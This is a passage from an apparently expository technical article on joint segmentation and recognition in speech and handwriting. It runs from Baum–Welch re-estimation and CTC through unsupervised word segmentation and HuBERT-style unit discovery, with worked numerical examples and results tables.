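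Baker also describes using re-estimation to learn how people pronounce a word. The program starts from the dictionary's list of sounds, allows for speakers inserting, skipping or replacing some of them, and estimates from examples how often each change occurs. This addresses Goldberg's observation that speakers do not always produce the sounds listed in the dictionary.

### Why the circle does not trap the method

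In the example, the probability of the sample rose in every round. Baum–Welch guarantees that it never falls. Write θ for the current models, θ′ for the new ones, A for an alignment and Y for the observations. Then

log P(Y | θ′) − log P(Y | θ) = log Σ_A P(A | Y, θ) · [P(A, Y | θ′) / P(A, Y | θ)]
≥ Σ_A P(A | Y, θ) · log [P(A, Y | θ′) / P(A, Y | θ)].

The first line is the logarithm of a weighted average, and the second is the weighted average of the logarithms, which can't be larger. If the new models were the same as the old ones, every ratio would be 1 and the second line would be zero. The weighted counts are the θ′ that maximizes the second line, so the second line is at least zero, and the improvement must be too. Baker adds that the probability must therefore converge, since it can't rise without limit.

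The circularity does no harm here because the program uses the same score, the probability of the observations given the transcript, when it estimates the boundaries and when it estimates the letters. Neither step has to be right before the other begins. Even a rough model of "l" makes some boundaries more likely than others, and even uncertain boundaries assign more of the ink in each "l" to the model of "l" than before. Alternating between units and circuits in a neural network, as Hu and colleagues recommend, is not guaranteed to be harmless in this way unless one score is used to judge both.

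The transcript provides the first evidence, as the flat start shows, and the repetition of letters provides more. If the program assigns part of an "o" to the following "l", its model of "l" must also fit the "l" in "al" and "el", where no "o" comes before it. HTK's training tool pools evidence across utterances, updating the models only after it has gone through all of them.

### Local optima and the starting point

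Baum–Welch never lowers the score, but it can stop before reaching the best one. *Speech Recognition Using Hidden Markov Models* (Paul, 1990) compares it to climbing a hill. It improves the initial models until it reaches a local maximum, where no small change helps, but there may be a higher peak elsewhere. Flat starts carry the same risk. The HTK manual expresses only a "hope" that enough models will align with the right sounds in the first round for the later rounds to work as intended.

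Paul also describes a shortcut called Viterbi training, which counts only the best alignment in each round and is much more sensitive to the initial models. Suppose someone has written "bl" in six slices: upright, round, round, round, upright, upright. The "b" should cover the first four, but the program starts with a boundary after slice 1, so its "b" is a single upright stroke. The program gives round slices a small probability of 0.01 under "b", since none have been assigned to "b" yet, and a probability of 0.6 under "l".

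With these models, the boundary after slice 1 is about 60 times as likely as the next most likely one. Viterbi training therefore chooses it again, arrives at the same models and stops. The slices then have a probability of about 0.034, compared with about 0.105 for a boundary after slice 4 and models fitted to it. Baum–Welch also gives a little weight to the boundary after slice 2. This makes "b" slightly rounder and so makes later boundaries more likely. After eight rounds, the boundary after slice 4 is the most likely. If the program had started by cutting the word into equal halves, Viterbi training would have found this boundary on its first attempt.

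Baum–Welch would have been stuck as well if the program had started with a probability of zero instead of 0.01. Baker points out that re-estimation never changes a zero. This is useful when the zero is known to be correct, for example because one sound cannot follow another, but it also makes a mistaken zero permanent.

One remedy is simulated annealing, which makes random changes, including some that lower the score, so that the search can leave a local peak. Paul reports that it needs far more computation and discards the initial models. Good initial models contain information about which peak to climb, and that information is lost.

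### When the likeliest model is not the best recogniser

Baum–Welch searches for the models that make the training data most probable, but even the best of these may not give the best recogniser. Maximising that probability is a good way to build a recogniser if there are enough data and speech behaves like a hidden Markov model, which it does not. For example, in a model whose nodes have arrows back to themselves, the most likely duration of a sound is always the shortest. Baker made a simplifying assumption of this kind about durations, and claimed only that it gave reasonable results and saved a lot of computation.

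A two-letter example shows how a wrong model can mislead. Suppose every "e" is 2 mm tall. Three-quarters of the "l"s are plain and 4 mm tall, and the rest have a flourish and are 14 mm tall. The program models each letter's height as a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation of 1 mm and fits only the centre. The most likely centre for "l" is the average height, 6.5 mm. If both letters are equally common, the program reads everything below the midpoint of 4.25 mm as "e", including every plain "l".

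If the centre for "l" were 5 mm, the curve would fit the "l"s less well, but the midpoint would be 3.5 mm and the program would read every letter correctly. The probability it gives to the right answer for a plain "l" would rise from 0.25 to 0.82. A model that allowed for two kinds of "l" would not have this conflict between fit and accuracy. The conflict arises because the model is wrong and the training criterion does not depend on which errors the misfit will cause.

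Bahl, Brown and colleagues (1986), in *Maximum mutual information estimation of hidden Markov model parameters for speech recognition*, therefore proposed a different criterion. Maximum likelihood makes the sum of log P(Yₙ | Wₙ) over the training samples as large as possible, where Yₙ is the sound and Wₙ its transcript. Mutual-information training instead maximises the sum of

log [ P(Yₙ | Wₙ) / Σ_W P(Yₙ | W) P(W) ],

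where the sum in the denominator runs over all the word sequences that the recogniser might choose. A model can thus improve its score by making the right words more likely or by making the wrong ones less likely. Training of this kind is called discriminative, because it rewards the model for telling the candidates apart. Bahl and colleagues tested the method against maximum likelihood in recognition experiments.

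The idea took some time to work in practice. The denominator takes a lot of computation because the program has to consider the competing words for every training sample. In 1990, Paul wrote that such criteria generally needed significantly more computation and had not improved recognition beyond small tasks. Corrective training, a related method that adjusts the models according to likely confusions, had brought modest improvements. CTC, a later method for training neural networks, also maximises the probability of the transcript given the signal.

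Maximum likelihood was nevertheless good enough to build useful systems. In *Acoustic Markov Models Used in the Tangora Speech Recognition*, Bahl, Brown and colleagues (1988) describe an IBM recogniser with a 20,000-word vocabulary that worked in real time and needed only about 20 minutes of speech from each new user. They attributed its accuracy and easy training largely to hidden Markov models. But users had to speak one word at a time, so Tangora only had to find the boundaries between sounds, not between words.

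### Four conditions for the joint search

This solution depends on a known alphabet, transcripts, order in time, and a score that adds up over neighbouring pieces. A joint search can work without some of these, but then it needs another source of evidence or another way to keep the computation manageable.

Baum–Welch changes what the letters look like but not how many there are. Researchers also choose how many states each letter or sound has and how those states connect. According to Paul, they could efficiently estimate a model's parameters but had no automatic way to choose its form, so they relied on their knowledge of speech. Stolcke and Omohundro (1994) learned part of this structure from data. For example, they built a large model from 37 samples of the word "often" and merged its states step by step. They found merging more robust and accurate than Baum–Welch, particularly with little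 training data. But how well the merged model generalised depended on how much weight they gave to a prior, an assumption about which models are plausible before seeing the data.

Without transcripts, the flat start would fail even in the example of "ol". If the program knew only that the word contained one "o" and one "l", in either order, both letters would by symmetry receive the same average share of round and upright slices, and their models would never differ. Researchers who later learned units of speech without transcripts had to find other evidence to tell the units apart. Transcripts also provide an independent test, because researchers can use them to count a recogniser's errors on recordings it was not trained on.

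Order in time keeps the number of candidates small, because each letter must cover an unbroken stretch and 31 slices contain only 496 stretches. If a letter could consist of any set of slices, each letter would have more than two billion candidates. The recursion would also lose its natural order, since there would be no point in the signal before which everything had been read.

The score has to add up over neighbouring pieces because the program keeps only the best-scoring reading for each state. This is safe only if the state contains everything about the past that affects later scores. Engineers can relax the condition by enlarging the states. For example, because neighbouring sounds blend, they gave each sound a separate model for each pair of neighbours. With 40 sounds, there are up to 40³ = 64,000 models, and many of the combinations would occur rarely or never in the training data,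 so tools such as HTK let similar models share their parameters. Dependencies over long distances are harder to include. The same person speaks every word of a recording, so the way they say the first word is evidence about how they will say the last. To use that evidence fully, the program would have to keep a record of the voice so far in each state, and it could rarely merge paths.

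## From 1990: neural networks trained without marked boundaries

Baum–Welch training needs a transcript that lists the letters in order. In *Integrated Segmentation and Recognition of Hand-Printed Numerals* (1990), Keeler, Rumelhart and Leow trained a neural network to read digits without labeling their order or positions. Each image contained two digits, and the training target gave only their identities, so "35" had the same target as "53".

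### Learning where the digits are

The network's first layer consists of feature detectors, each looking at a small patch of the image. The detectors form sheets, and all those in a sheet share the same weights, so they detect the same feature in different places. Above them are ten more sheets, one for each digit. The unit for digit i at position j has the activation

Xᵢⱼ = exp(ηᵢⱼ),

where ηᵢⱼ is a weighted sum of the features near that position, plus a bias. Keeler and colleagues interpret Xᵢⱼ as the evidence that digit i is at position j. More exactly, it is a likelihood ratio, which is above 1 if the features favour the digit being there and below 1 if they count against it.

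The last two layers have no trainable weights. They add up the evidence for each digit over all positions and turn the sum into a probability that the digit is somewhere in the image:

Sᵢ = Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ, pᵢ = Sᵢ / (1 + Sᵢ).

Let tᵢ be 1 if digit i is in the image and 0 if it isn't. Training maximises the sum of tᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ) over the ten digits. The derivative of this with respect to ηᵢⱼ shows how strongly training pushes on each position:

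(tᵢ − pᵢ) · Xᵢⱼ / Sᵢ.

The factor tᵢ − pᵢ is the error for the whole image, and Xᵢⱼ / Sᵢ is the position's share of the evidence. Suppose the evidence for a "3" at three positions is 1, 3 and 16. The sum is 20, so the network gives a probability of 20/21, or about 0.95, that the image contains a "3".

| Position | Evidence | Share | Push if there is a "3" | Push if there is no "3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
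| left | 1 | 0.05 | +0.002 | −0.05 |
| middle | 3 | 0.15 | +0.007 | −0.14 |
| right | 16 | 0.80 | +0.038 | −0.76 |

If the image contains a "3", the network is nearly right and all the corrections are small. If it doesn't, most of the correction goes to the position that caused the false alarm.

These shares do the same job as the alignment weights in Baum–Welch training. Keeler and colleagues point out that Xᵢⱼ / Sᵢ is the probability that the digit is at position j, assuming it occurs exactly once. The current detectors give an estimate of the digits' positions, and that estimate determines which parts of the image shape the detectors next.

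The rule also makes positions compete. If training raised the three values of η by 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80, the evidence would become about 1.05, 3.5 and 35.6, and the right-hand position's share would grow from 80% to 89%. This could reinforce a wrong guess, but the units in a sheet share their weights, so training can't strengthen the response at a position in one image without changing the detector everywhere. A detector that responded to a neighbouring "5" as if it were a "3" would give false positives in all the images that contain a "5" and no "3".

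Keeler and colleagues made their images by placing digits from financial documents side by side with slightly random spacing. They had about 9,000 digits for training and 1,800 for testing. In the main test, the digits touched or overlapped about 15% of the time, and the network read about 81% of the pairs correctly, or about 90% per digit, since 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Its accuracy on isolated digits was about 95%, so adding a neighbouring digit roughly doubled the error rate.

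The network still read most pairs correctly when the digits were moved closer together. At a distance where the digits in about half the pairs touched or overlapped, it read about 80% of pairs correctly, and people couldn't read about half of the ones it missed either. When the digits in two-thirds of the pairs touched, it read about 74% correctly. These figures come from a test on only 100 pairs, so differences of a few points mean little.

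Keeler and colleagues claimed that their network could handle touching and broken digits that most conventional systems could not, but they did not claim that it was better overall. They also did not measure how well it located the digits. They saw sharp peaks of evidence above the digits and thought one could presumably recover the positions from these peaks, but they listed this as future work.

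### What the missing order costs

The follow-up, Keeler and Rumelhart's *A Self-Organizing Integrated Segmentation And Recognition Neural Net*, used handwritten numbers from census forms. Training began with about 33,000 digits segmented by hand and continued with another 45,000 in unsegmented numbers of two or three digits. The hand segmentation mainly saved time and slightly improved accuracy. Marking only the centre of each digit worked just as well.

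Keeler and Rumelhart read numbers of up to six digits directly from the sheets of evidence, without adding up the positions. The peaks therefore had to be in the right order, although they could be some distance from the true centres. The system used two networks and rejected any number on which they disagreed. It accepted 83% of 1,000 numbers and was 99.3% accurate on those.

Numbers with repeated digits made training difficult. In "288", the two "8"s share a single target. Suppose the evidence for them is 2 and 40. The network already gives a probability of 42/43 that the image contains an "8", so almost no error remains to train on, and the weaker "8" receives less than 5% of it. A digit repeats in 10% of random two-digit numbers and 28% of random three-digit numbers. Keeler and Rumelhart found that the network could still learn from numbers this short. They expected it to fail on ten-digit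 numbers if all ten targets were switched on, because it would then have nothing to discriminate. They concluded that using the order of the digits in training should help.

### Cutting too often and regrouping

Other engineers kept a separate segmenter but no longer relied on all its cuts being correct. In this method, called over-segmentation, the segmenter cut the ink wherever a boundary was at all plausible, and a later search determined which pieces belonged together. Goldberg's speech segmenter had also erred toward too many boundaries.

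The handwriting recogniser that Apple shipped with its Newton handheld computers from late 1995 treated the user's pen strokes as the smallest pieces. It grouped neighbouring strokes into every plausible candidate character, and a neural network gave each candidate a score for each letter. The program then searched for the best sequence of candidates that used every stroke exactly once. The same strokes could be read as "dog" or "clog", depending on whether the first two formed one letter. The search also considered word breaks, treating a gap between strokes as evidence for or against a space, but not as decisive.

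This is the same kind of best-path search as in the "clark" and "dark" example. Scoring is harder here because most candidates are not letters. A network trained only on whole letters may give the left half of a "d" a high score as a "c". In *Recognition-based Segmentation of On-line Hand-printed Words*, Schenkel, Weissman and colleagues therefore ran their segmenter on the training data and used its wrong candidates as negative examples. This reduced their error rates by more than half.

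Apple's engineers did the same and found that the recogniser with the best score on single characters was not the best one to use inside the search. A piece of one letter can look like another whole letter, such as "l" or "o", so training the network to reject pieces made it slightly worse at recognising single characters but much better at recognising words. Another change, which made the network give more probability to its second and third choices, had a similar effect. An exaggerated version of this change raised character errors from 9.5% to 12.4% but reduced word errors from 31.6% to 22.7%.

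Joined handwriting has no pen lifts between letters, but over-segmentation can use other cues. In *Recognition-based Segmentation of On-line Cursive Handwriting*, Flann cut the ink into strokes wherever the pen stopped moving up or down. Six networks, one for each fragment length from one to six strokes, scored every fragment, and Flann then searched a list of 10,748 words for the best match. In one sample of "are", the pieces could also be read as "cvre", which the word list ruled out.

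Flann's search started from both ends of the word because a badly written first letter could otherwise misdirect it. The system misread 6.2% of words on average when it had training samples from the same writer, and 10.8% when it had none. There were only ten writers, and error rates for writers new to the system ranged from 5.2% to 31.1%. People had to cut the training words into letters by hand, so the system located and identified letters jointly only during recognition.

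### When pen lifts beat learned cuts

Schenkel and colleagues compared two sources of candidate letters. One system used pen lifts and spaces as tentative cuts. The other moved a window over the ink in small steps, and at each step the network scored the window's contents as one of the 26 capital letters or as "nil", meaning no letter. In both systems, a best-path search chose the final reading. The window system required a "nil" between letters, so the search could tell the two "O"s of "LOOP" from a single long one.

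| Words misread | Cuts from pen lifts | Cuts found by the network |
|---|---|---|
| Short strings, no dictionary | 18% | 21% |
| Short strings, with dictionary | 15% | 17% |
| English words, no dictionary | 33% | 48% |
| English words, with dictionary | 13% | 21% |

The pen-lift method did better in every case. *Recognition-Based Segmentation of Online Run-on Handprinted Words* (Weissman, 1994), the journal article on the same comparison, reports a best word error of 11% with an 80,000-word dictionary. According to the conference paper, this result came from the pen-lift method with two different networks voting, so it isn't directly comparable to the 21% for a single network.

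The comparison is more informative about printed capitals than about learned segmentation in general. Very few of the writers joined their letters, so there was nearly always a pen lift where a cut was needed. The window system could read a "LOOP" with joined letters, which the pen-lift system could not. Schenkel and colleagues expected the window system to do best on cursive writing but had no direct evidence yet. The two networks also differed in size and number of layers. Still, the results show that learning the boundaries from examples is not in itself an improvement when a simple physical cue already marks nearly all of them. The pen-lift system did not rely entirely on that cue, since its search could ignore any of the cuts made at pen lifts.

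### Training on whole words

In these systems, engineers trained the network on single letters or fragments and added the search afterwards. In 1998, a team at AT&T described the graph transformer network, in which the parts are trained together. (The name is unrelated to the transformers behind current language models.) Each stage takes a graph of alternatives and produces another. One graph contains the possible ways to group the pieces of ink, the next adds the possible letters for each group with their penalties, and another keeps only the sequences that a dictionary or grammar allows.

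The search consists of adding values and choosing the smallest, so one can calculate how a small change in any letter's penalty would affect the final result. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, can then carry this information back into the letter recogniser. Each training example needs to be labelled only with its word.

In the five-slice example, "clark" had a cost of 1.8 and "dark" 1.9. Suppose the correct word is "dark" and there is no word list. Training compares the best path for the correct word with the best path overall. It lowers the cost of "d" on the first two slices, and raises the costs of "c" on slice 1 and "l" on slice 2. The letters "a", "r" and "k" are on both paths, so their adjustments cancel. The recogniser therefore learns not to split this "d", although nobody marked a boundary.

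If training only lowered the penalty on the correct path, a network could give every letter a penalty of zero on any piece of ink, and wrong words would score as well as the correct one. Hidden Markov models avoid this because their probabilities must sum to one, so making some observations more likely makes others less likely. A graph transformer network avoids it by also raising the penalties on competing readings, much as in the mutual-information training that Bahl and colleagues had proposed for speech. A refined version considers all paths, weighting each by its probability.

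The AT&T team tested this on 881 lower-case words written with a pen. They trained the recogniser on single characters, then on whole words.

| Words misread | Before word-level training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Over-segmentation, no dictionary | 22.5% | 17% |
| Over-segmentation, with dictionary | 4.6% | 3.2% |
| Network swept over the whole word, no dictionary | 38% | 26% |

Training the parts together reduced the errors by a quarter to a third in each case. Over-segmentation still performed better than the swept network, as in Schenkel and colleagues' comparison. Joint training and leaving the cuts entirely to the network were separate choices, and only joint training clearly helped in these tests.

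### Connectionist temporal classification

In *Connectionist Temporal Classification*, Graves, Fernández and colleagues (2006) removed the separate segmenter from both training and recognition. Their method, CTC, uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information from one short frame of the recording to the next. The network in the paper ran in both directions, so its output at each frame could depend on the whole recording. For each frame, the network outputs a probability for each label and for an extra symbol, the blank, which means "no label here".

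A path π picks one symbol for each of the T frames. Its probability is the product of the network's outputs yₜ along it. To turn a path into a transcript, one merges repeated symbols that are next to each other and then deletes the blanks. With "–" for the blank, "aa–ab" becomes "aab", and the blank is what keeps the first two letters apart. The probability of a transcript l is the sum over all the paths that produce it:

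P(l | x) = Σ_π Πₜ yₜ(πₜ).

Suppose a recording of "to" has three frames, and the network gives these probabilities:

| Frame | t | o | blank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Of the 27 possible paths, five produce "to":

| Path | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| t t o | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108 | 23% |
| t o o | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.108 | 23% |
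| t – o | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144 | 31% |
| t o – | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.054 | 12% |
| – t o | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.054 | 12% |

The transcript therefore has a probability of 0.468. Training increases this probability without choosing among the paths. In each frame, it moves the network's outputs towards the symbols in the five paths, weighting each path by its share of the total probability. In frame 2, paths with "t" have 35% of the total, paths with "o" have 35% and the path with a blank has 31%, so training raises "t" and "o" from 0.3 and lowers the blank from 0.4.

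Listing the paths soon becomes impossible. Ten different sounds in 100 frames already have more than 10²¹. Graves and colleagues use a recursion like the one in Baum–Welch. They put blanks around and between the labels, so "to" becomes "– t – o –", and let α(t, s) be the total probability of having reached symbol s of this sequence by frame t. Then

α(t, s) = [α(t−1, s) + α(t−1, s−1) + α(t−1, s−2)] · yₜ(s),

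where the last term in the brackets applies only when a path may skip a blank between two different labels. In the example, the program reaches 0.414 for paths that end in "o" and 0.054 for paths that end in the final blank, which again gives 0.468. For ten sounds in 100 frames, it needs only 2,100 values of α.

Adding up the paths can change which transcript is chosen, as well as how the network is trained. Suppose a recording has two frames, and in each the blank (–) has a probability of 0.6 and "a" has 0.4. The most likely path is two blanks, with a probability of 0.36, so taking the best path gives an empty transcript. But "a" is the more likely transcript, because its three paths, "a a", "a –" and "– a", have a total probability of 0.64. Graves and colleagues knew of no efficient general method for finding the most likely transcript. They used either the best path or a slower search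 over possible beginnings of the transcript, which usually did better.

They tested CTC on TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences in which people have marked the start and end of every sound. The task was to list the sounds in each sentence, and CTC did this without using the marks. It made fewer errors than a hidden Markov model, and fewer than a hybrid in which a hidden Markov model handled the sequence and a network of the same design as CTC's classified the frames. The comparison with the hybrid shows that the gain did not come just from using a better network. Later, Fernández, Graves and Schmidhuber (2008) reported an error rate of 24.6% in *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC*, about the same as the best published results, which came from combining several classifiers.

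### Correct transcripts, misplaced boundaries

None of these error rates depends on where the network placed the sounds. Graves and colleagues count the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the correct transcript, and divide by the transcript's length. The training objective doesn't depend on the placement either. Suppose one network outputs "t", "o" and a blank in three successive frames, and another outputs a blank, "t" and "o", each with a probability of 0.98 per frame. Each network then gives its own path a probability of 0.94. If the "t" was in the first frame and the "o" in the second, the second network places both sounds one frame late, but it has the same training score and error rate as the first.

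Graves and colleagues illustrate the difference with the outputs of two networks for the words "the sound of". The network trained frame by frame is trained to output each sound throughout its marked stretch, and training penalises it for a misplaced boundary even when it has identified the sound. The CTC network outputs a short spike for each sound, with blanks between. Where one sound always follows another, such as the closure before a "d" and its release, the two spikes tend to appear together. A single phrase can't show how far spikes usually are from the sounds, but it does show that a network doesn't need to represent how long each sound lasts to output the correct sequence.

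A simplified case shows how the sum over paths can produce spikes. Suppose the transcript of a ten-frame recording is one letter. Early in training, the outputs hardly depend on the sound, so let the letter have the same probability q in every frame and the blank 1 − q. In any path that produces the transcript, the letter fills one unbroken stretch of one to ten frames. At q = 0.5, the 55 possible stretches are equally likely, and their average length is four frames.

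Training therefore moves q towards 0.4. The blank is now the more likely symbol in every frame, which favours paths with more blanks. The average stretch shrinks to 2.3 frames. Setting q to 0.23 to match this average shortens the stretch to 1.4 frames, and further rounds bring it to about 1.1. The true length of the sound does not affect this result. Training also doesn't determine the position of the spike, because all ten one-frame stretches have the same probability.

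Zeyer, Beck and colleagues analysed this behaviour by treating CTC as a special case of training a combined network and hidden Markov model on the sum over all state sequences. They showed that a state prior, which corrects for how common each symbol is overall, can prevent the spikes. In the simplified case, this means dividing the letter's output, q, by its overall frequency, also q, and the blank's output, 1 − q, by its overall frequency, also 1 − q. Both results are 1, so all 55 stretches remain equally likely and the average length stays at four frames.

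A prior of this kind addresses the width of the spikes, but they can still be in the wrong place. Zeyer and colleagues also discuss how a network that is recurrent in both directions can place a label away from the evidence for it. Such a network can carry evidence of a "t" to an earlier or later frame before it outputs the label. They propose training a feed-forward network jointly with the recurrent one. A feed-forward network has no memory of the rest of the recording, so it can recognise a sound only from the frames it receives as input.

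Poor boundaries are arguably not a failure of CTC, because its purpose is to transcribe. A spike shows that the network has identified a sound, which is enough for someone who wants only the text, so good transcripts are no evidence of good boundaries. Similarly, researchers train end-to-end dictionaries partly to preserve a language model's output, but a dictionary could do this without finding the units that the model computes with.

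Hidden Markov models constrain the boundaries more than CTC networks do. They model the probability of the sound given the transcript, so they have to account for each frame with some letter's model, whereas a CTC network can output a blank for most of a letter without penalty. The boundaries from a hidden Markov model can still be wrong, partly because it makes poor assumptions about durations.

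People who need the boundaries usually have the transcript already, for example when they add subtitles or measure vowel length. They can use forced alignment, which runs the best-path search but allows only paths that produce the known transcript. This guarantees the correct words, so the only meaningful test is to compare the boundaries with hand-marked ones. A CTC network can also provide a forced alignment, but if each sound is a one-frame spike, another rule must set the sound's start and end.

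Many later speech recognisers, including those that generate text piece by piece from a representation of the whole recording, also learn from transcripts without marked boundaries. They may still cut long recordings at pauses or into windows of fixed length, but mainly to keep the input manageable. Within each segment, the recogniser doesn't need to decide where one sound ends and the next begins. If a user wants the time of each word, the recogniser has to predict it as an extra output, or a separate alignment step has to find it.

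## From 1995: finding the units of speech without transcripts

Baum–Welch and CTC learn from transcripts, which supply the alphabet and the order of the letters. Someone who studies a trained neural network has neither a list of its features nor a record of which ones it used on a given input. Researchers who want to learn the words and sounds of an unwritten language from recordings are in a similar position. They have to find out what the units are, how many there are, and where each begins and ends. Some began with an easier version, in which the sounds are known and only the words have to be found.

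### Words as a way to shorten a text

Suppose someone removes the spaces from a text in which each letter takes 5 bits. A learner can shorten the text by storing "dog" in a word list and writing a short code wherever it occurs. The entry takes 20 bits, 15 for the letters and 5 for a mark at the end. If the code takes 6 bits, each use saves 9, so the entry reduces the total length once "dog" occurs at least three times. An entry for the whole sentence "thedogisasleep" would take 75 bits, which is more than it could save if the sentence occurs only once.

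The description length is the size of the word list plus the size of the coded text, and the best segmentation has the smallest total. Michael Brent and Timothy Cartwright used this principle to find words in unsegmented text, and Carl de Marcken adopted it in *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, a thesis on learning from text and speech. The total must include the size of the list because a learner that only maximises the probability of the text will store every utterance whole, as Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson explain in *A Bayesian framework for word segmentation* (2009). Any list of reusable words gives some probability to sentences that are not in the text, which leaves less for the sentences that are. Baum–Welch doesn't need to count the size of a list because its alphabet is fixed.

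Finding the shortest description is hard, so Brent and Cartwright could only analyse about 170 utterances. In 1999 Brent published a faster program, based on a related probabilistic score, that went through the text once and split each utterance using the earlier ones as a guide.

De Marcken also warns in the thesis that a statistical score can rank grammars that all fit the evidence, but the best-scoring one may not be the kind the researcher wants unless the class of models meets certain conditions. Goldwater and colleagues found a clear case of this problem.

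### Why independent words merge

The data were 9,790 utterances by adults to children aged 13 to 23 months, containing 33,399 words in total and 1,321 distinct words. The text was written in phonemes, the sounds that distinguish words in a language. The learner's input marked where utterances ended but not where words did.

In their first model, each word is independent of the one before. After n words, the probability that the next word is w is

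P(w) = (n_w + α P₀(w)) / (n + α),

where n_w is the number of times w has already occurred. P₀(w) is the probability of inventing w from scratch, which shrinks with every phoneme, and α sets how readily the model invents words. New words are therefore expensive, especially long ones, and repeated words are cheap. In the second model, the probability of a word also depends on the word before it.

Goldwater and colleagues fitted both models with Gibbs sampling. The program started with an arbitrary segmentation and made 20,000 passes through the text. On each pass, at every possible boundary position, it randomly sampled whether to put a boundary there, using the model's probabilities given all the other boundaries.

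| | Independent words | Words that depend on the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed boundaries that were right | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| True boundaries found | 62.2% | 80.8% |
| Word score | 53.8 | 72.3 |
| Proposed words that were really several words | 29.3% | 12.0% |

The word score combines the share of proposed words that were correct with the share of true words that the program found. The first model missed many boundaries because it took common phrases such as "what's that" and "do you" for single words. A re-implementation, *Using Context to Improve Word Segmentation* (2025), also found that the second model did better than the first.

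A calculation in bits shows why this happens. An item with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits in an ideal code. Suppose "the" has a probability of 0.1, "dog" 0.02, and the pair "the dog" 0.015. If the words were independent, the pair would have a probability of 0.002. After "the", the probability of "dog" is 0.015 / 0.1 = 0.15.

| How the learner codes "the dog" | Bits |
|---|---|
| two independent words | log₂(1 / (0.1 × 0.02)) = 8.97 |
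| one merged word | log₂(1 / 0.015) = 6.06 |
| two words, with "dog" predicted from "the" | log₂(1 / (0.1 × 0.15)) = 6.06 |

A learner that treats words as independent saves 2.9 bits each time it uses the merged word "thedog". By the bit counts above, the entry for that word takes 35 bits, so it takes 13 uses to save more than that. A learner that can predict "dog" from "the" already saves those 2.9 bits, so merging gains nothing, though it also needs some bits to store the fact that the two words go together.

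The real text contains much stronger dependencies. "That" makes up 2.4% of all the words but 46% of the words after "what's". Increasing the penalty for new entries doesn't solve the problem, because the learner incurs the penalty once per entry but benefits every time it uses the entry. Goldwater and colleagues tested this by giving the first model the correct word list and making any other entry about 100,000 times less probable. Merged words still made up 21% of the words it proposed. When they randomly shuffled the words of the text to make them independent, the same model's score without the word list rose from 53.8 to 95.6.

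Brent's 1999 program also treats words as independent, yet it scored 68.2 and merged only 6% of its words. Goldwater and colleagues found that this was due to its search. Under Brent's own model, their merged segmentation was more probable than both the one his program had found and the correct one. The program did well because its search missed the more probable segmentation, and a better search would have made its segmentation less accurate.

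In general, if a learner can't represent the fact that two things go together, it can still capture that fact by turning them into one unit. Composed features such as "red square" could arise in this way too. But adding the missing interactions helps only if the learner can recognise the units. *Unsupervised neural and Bayesian models for zero-resource speech processing* (2017) describes an attempt to find words in strings of sound units that programs had discovered from audio. Different recordings of the same word produced very different strings. Models that treated words as independent did poorly, and models that included dependence between words did even worse, because they had to learn which words follow which before they had found the words.

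### Learning sounds and boundaries together

*A Nonparametric Bayesian Approach to Acoustic Model Discovery* (Lee and Glass, 2012) describes a program that starts from audio alone. It infers the boundaries between segments, sorts them into units and learns a hidden Markov model for each unit, all within one probabilistic model. Like Goldwater and colleagues' program, it uses Gibbs sampling. At each possible boundary, it compares how well the current units explain the surrounding audio as one segment and as two.

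When the program chooses a unit for a segment, the existing unit c has the weight

n_c · P(segment | c),

where n_c is the number of other segments it has assigned to c. A unit with 10 segments is therefore as likely a choice as one with 30 if it fits the new segment three times as well. A new unit always has some weight too, so nobody has to fix the number of units in advance.

The program chose from candidate boundaries that a simple method had proposed based on changes in the sound. About half the candidates were wrong, but they included 87% of the true boundaries in the TIMIT sentences. The program selected 76% of the true boundaries, and 76% of its selections were right. An earlier method that treated segmentation as a separate task had found 75% of the true boundaries, but only 67% of its selections were right. Another method that segmented separately did about as well as the joint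 program, but its developers had supplied the number of boundaries in each sentence.

The program ended up with 169 units, whereas TIMIT's labels distinguish 48 sounds. Three of the units stood for the vowel in "cat", including one for the vowel before sounds such as "t" and another for the vowel before sounds such as "n". Engineers who had transcripts had deliberately given each sound a separate model for each pair of neighbours. The program made the same division without being designed to, probably because its model had no other way to represent how neighbouring sounds affect each other. In Goldwater and colleagues' work, interactions between words had instead led to words being merged.

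Lee and Glass also used the units to search recordings for ten spoken keywords. On average, 63% of the top results were right, compared with 57% for sound models trained on transcribed Thai and 74% for models trained on transcribed English. The Thai models did slightly better than the units on a second measure. Lee and Glass credited joint learning for their results, but they compared their program with other people's systems, which also differed from it in other ways.

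### Alternating between clustering and prediction

Most recent systems learn their units with neural networks. HuBERT, a network for speech from 2021, alternates between clustering and prediction. Poli, Khentout and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoPhon*, trained versions of it as follows:

1. Describe each short frame of the recordings by simple acoustic measurements, and sort the frames into 100 clusters with K-means, a method that assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of centres and then moves each centre to the average of its items.
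2. Hide parts of the recordings and train a network to predict the cluster of each hidden frame from the surrounding speech.
3. Sort the activations of one of the network's layers into 500 clusters, and train again with these clusters as the labels.

The first clusters are crude, but the network can predict a hidden label only from the surrounding speech. It can't predict random variation in a single frame, so it has to rely on regularities such as which sounds tend to follow each other. Ortiz Tandazo, Khentout and colleagues (2025) report in *MauBERT* that the resulting units still depend partly on who is speaking. This may be partly because a speaker's voice stays the same throughout a recording, which makes it predictable too.

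The two steps of HuBERT's training optimise different scores, unlike those of Baum–Welch. Clustering minimises the distance between activations and cluster centres, prediction minimises the error on the hidden labels, and the labels change from one round to the next. Researchers therefore need another way to choose a layer. Poli and colleagues used a test of whether two recordings of a syllable such as "bag" are closer to each other than to a recording of "beg". The test needs labelled speech, which they took from a set of languages reserved for development.

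The resulting units are usually smaller than phonemes. According to Ortiz Tandazo and colleagues, they typically last 20 to 40 milliseconds, compared with about 70 for a phoneme, and a system has 100 to 1,000 of them, compared with 10 to 100 phonemes in a language.

### How well the units match phonemes

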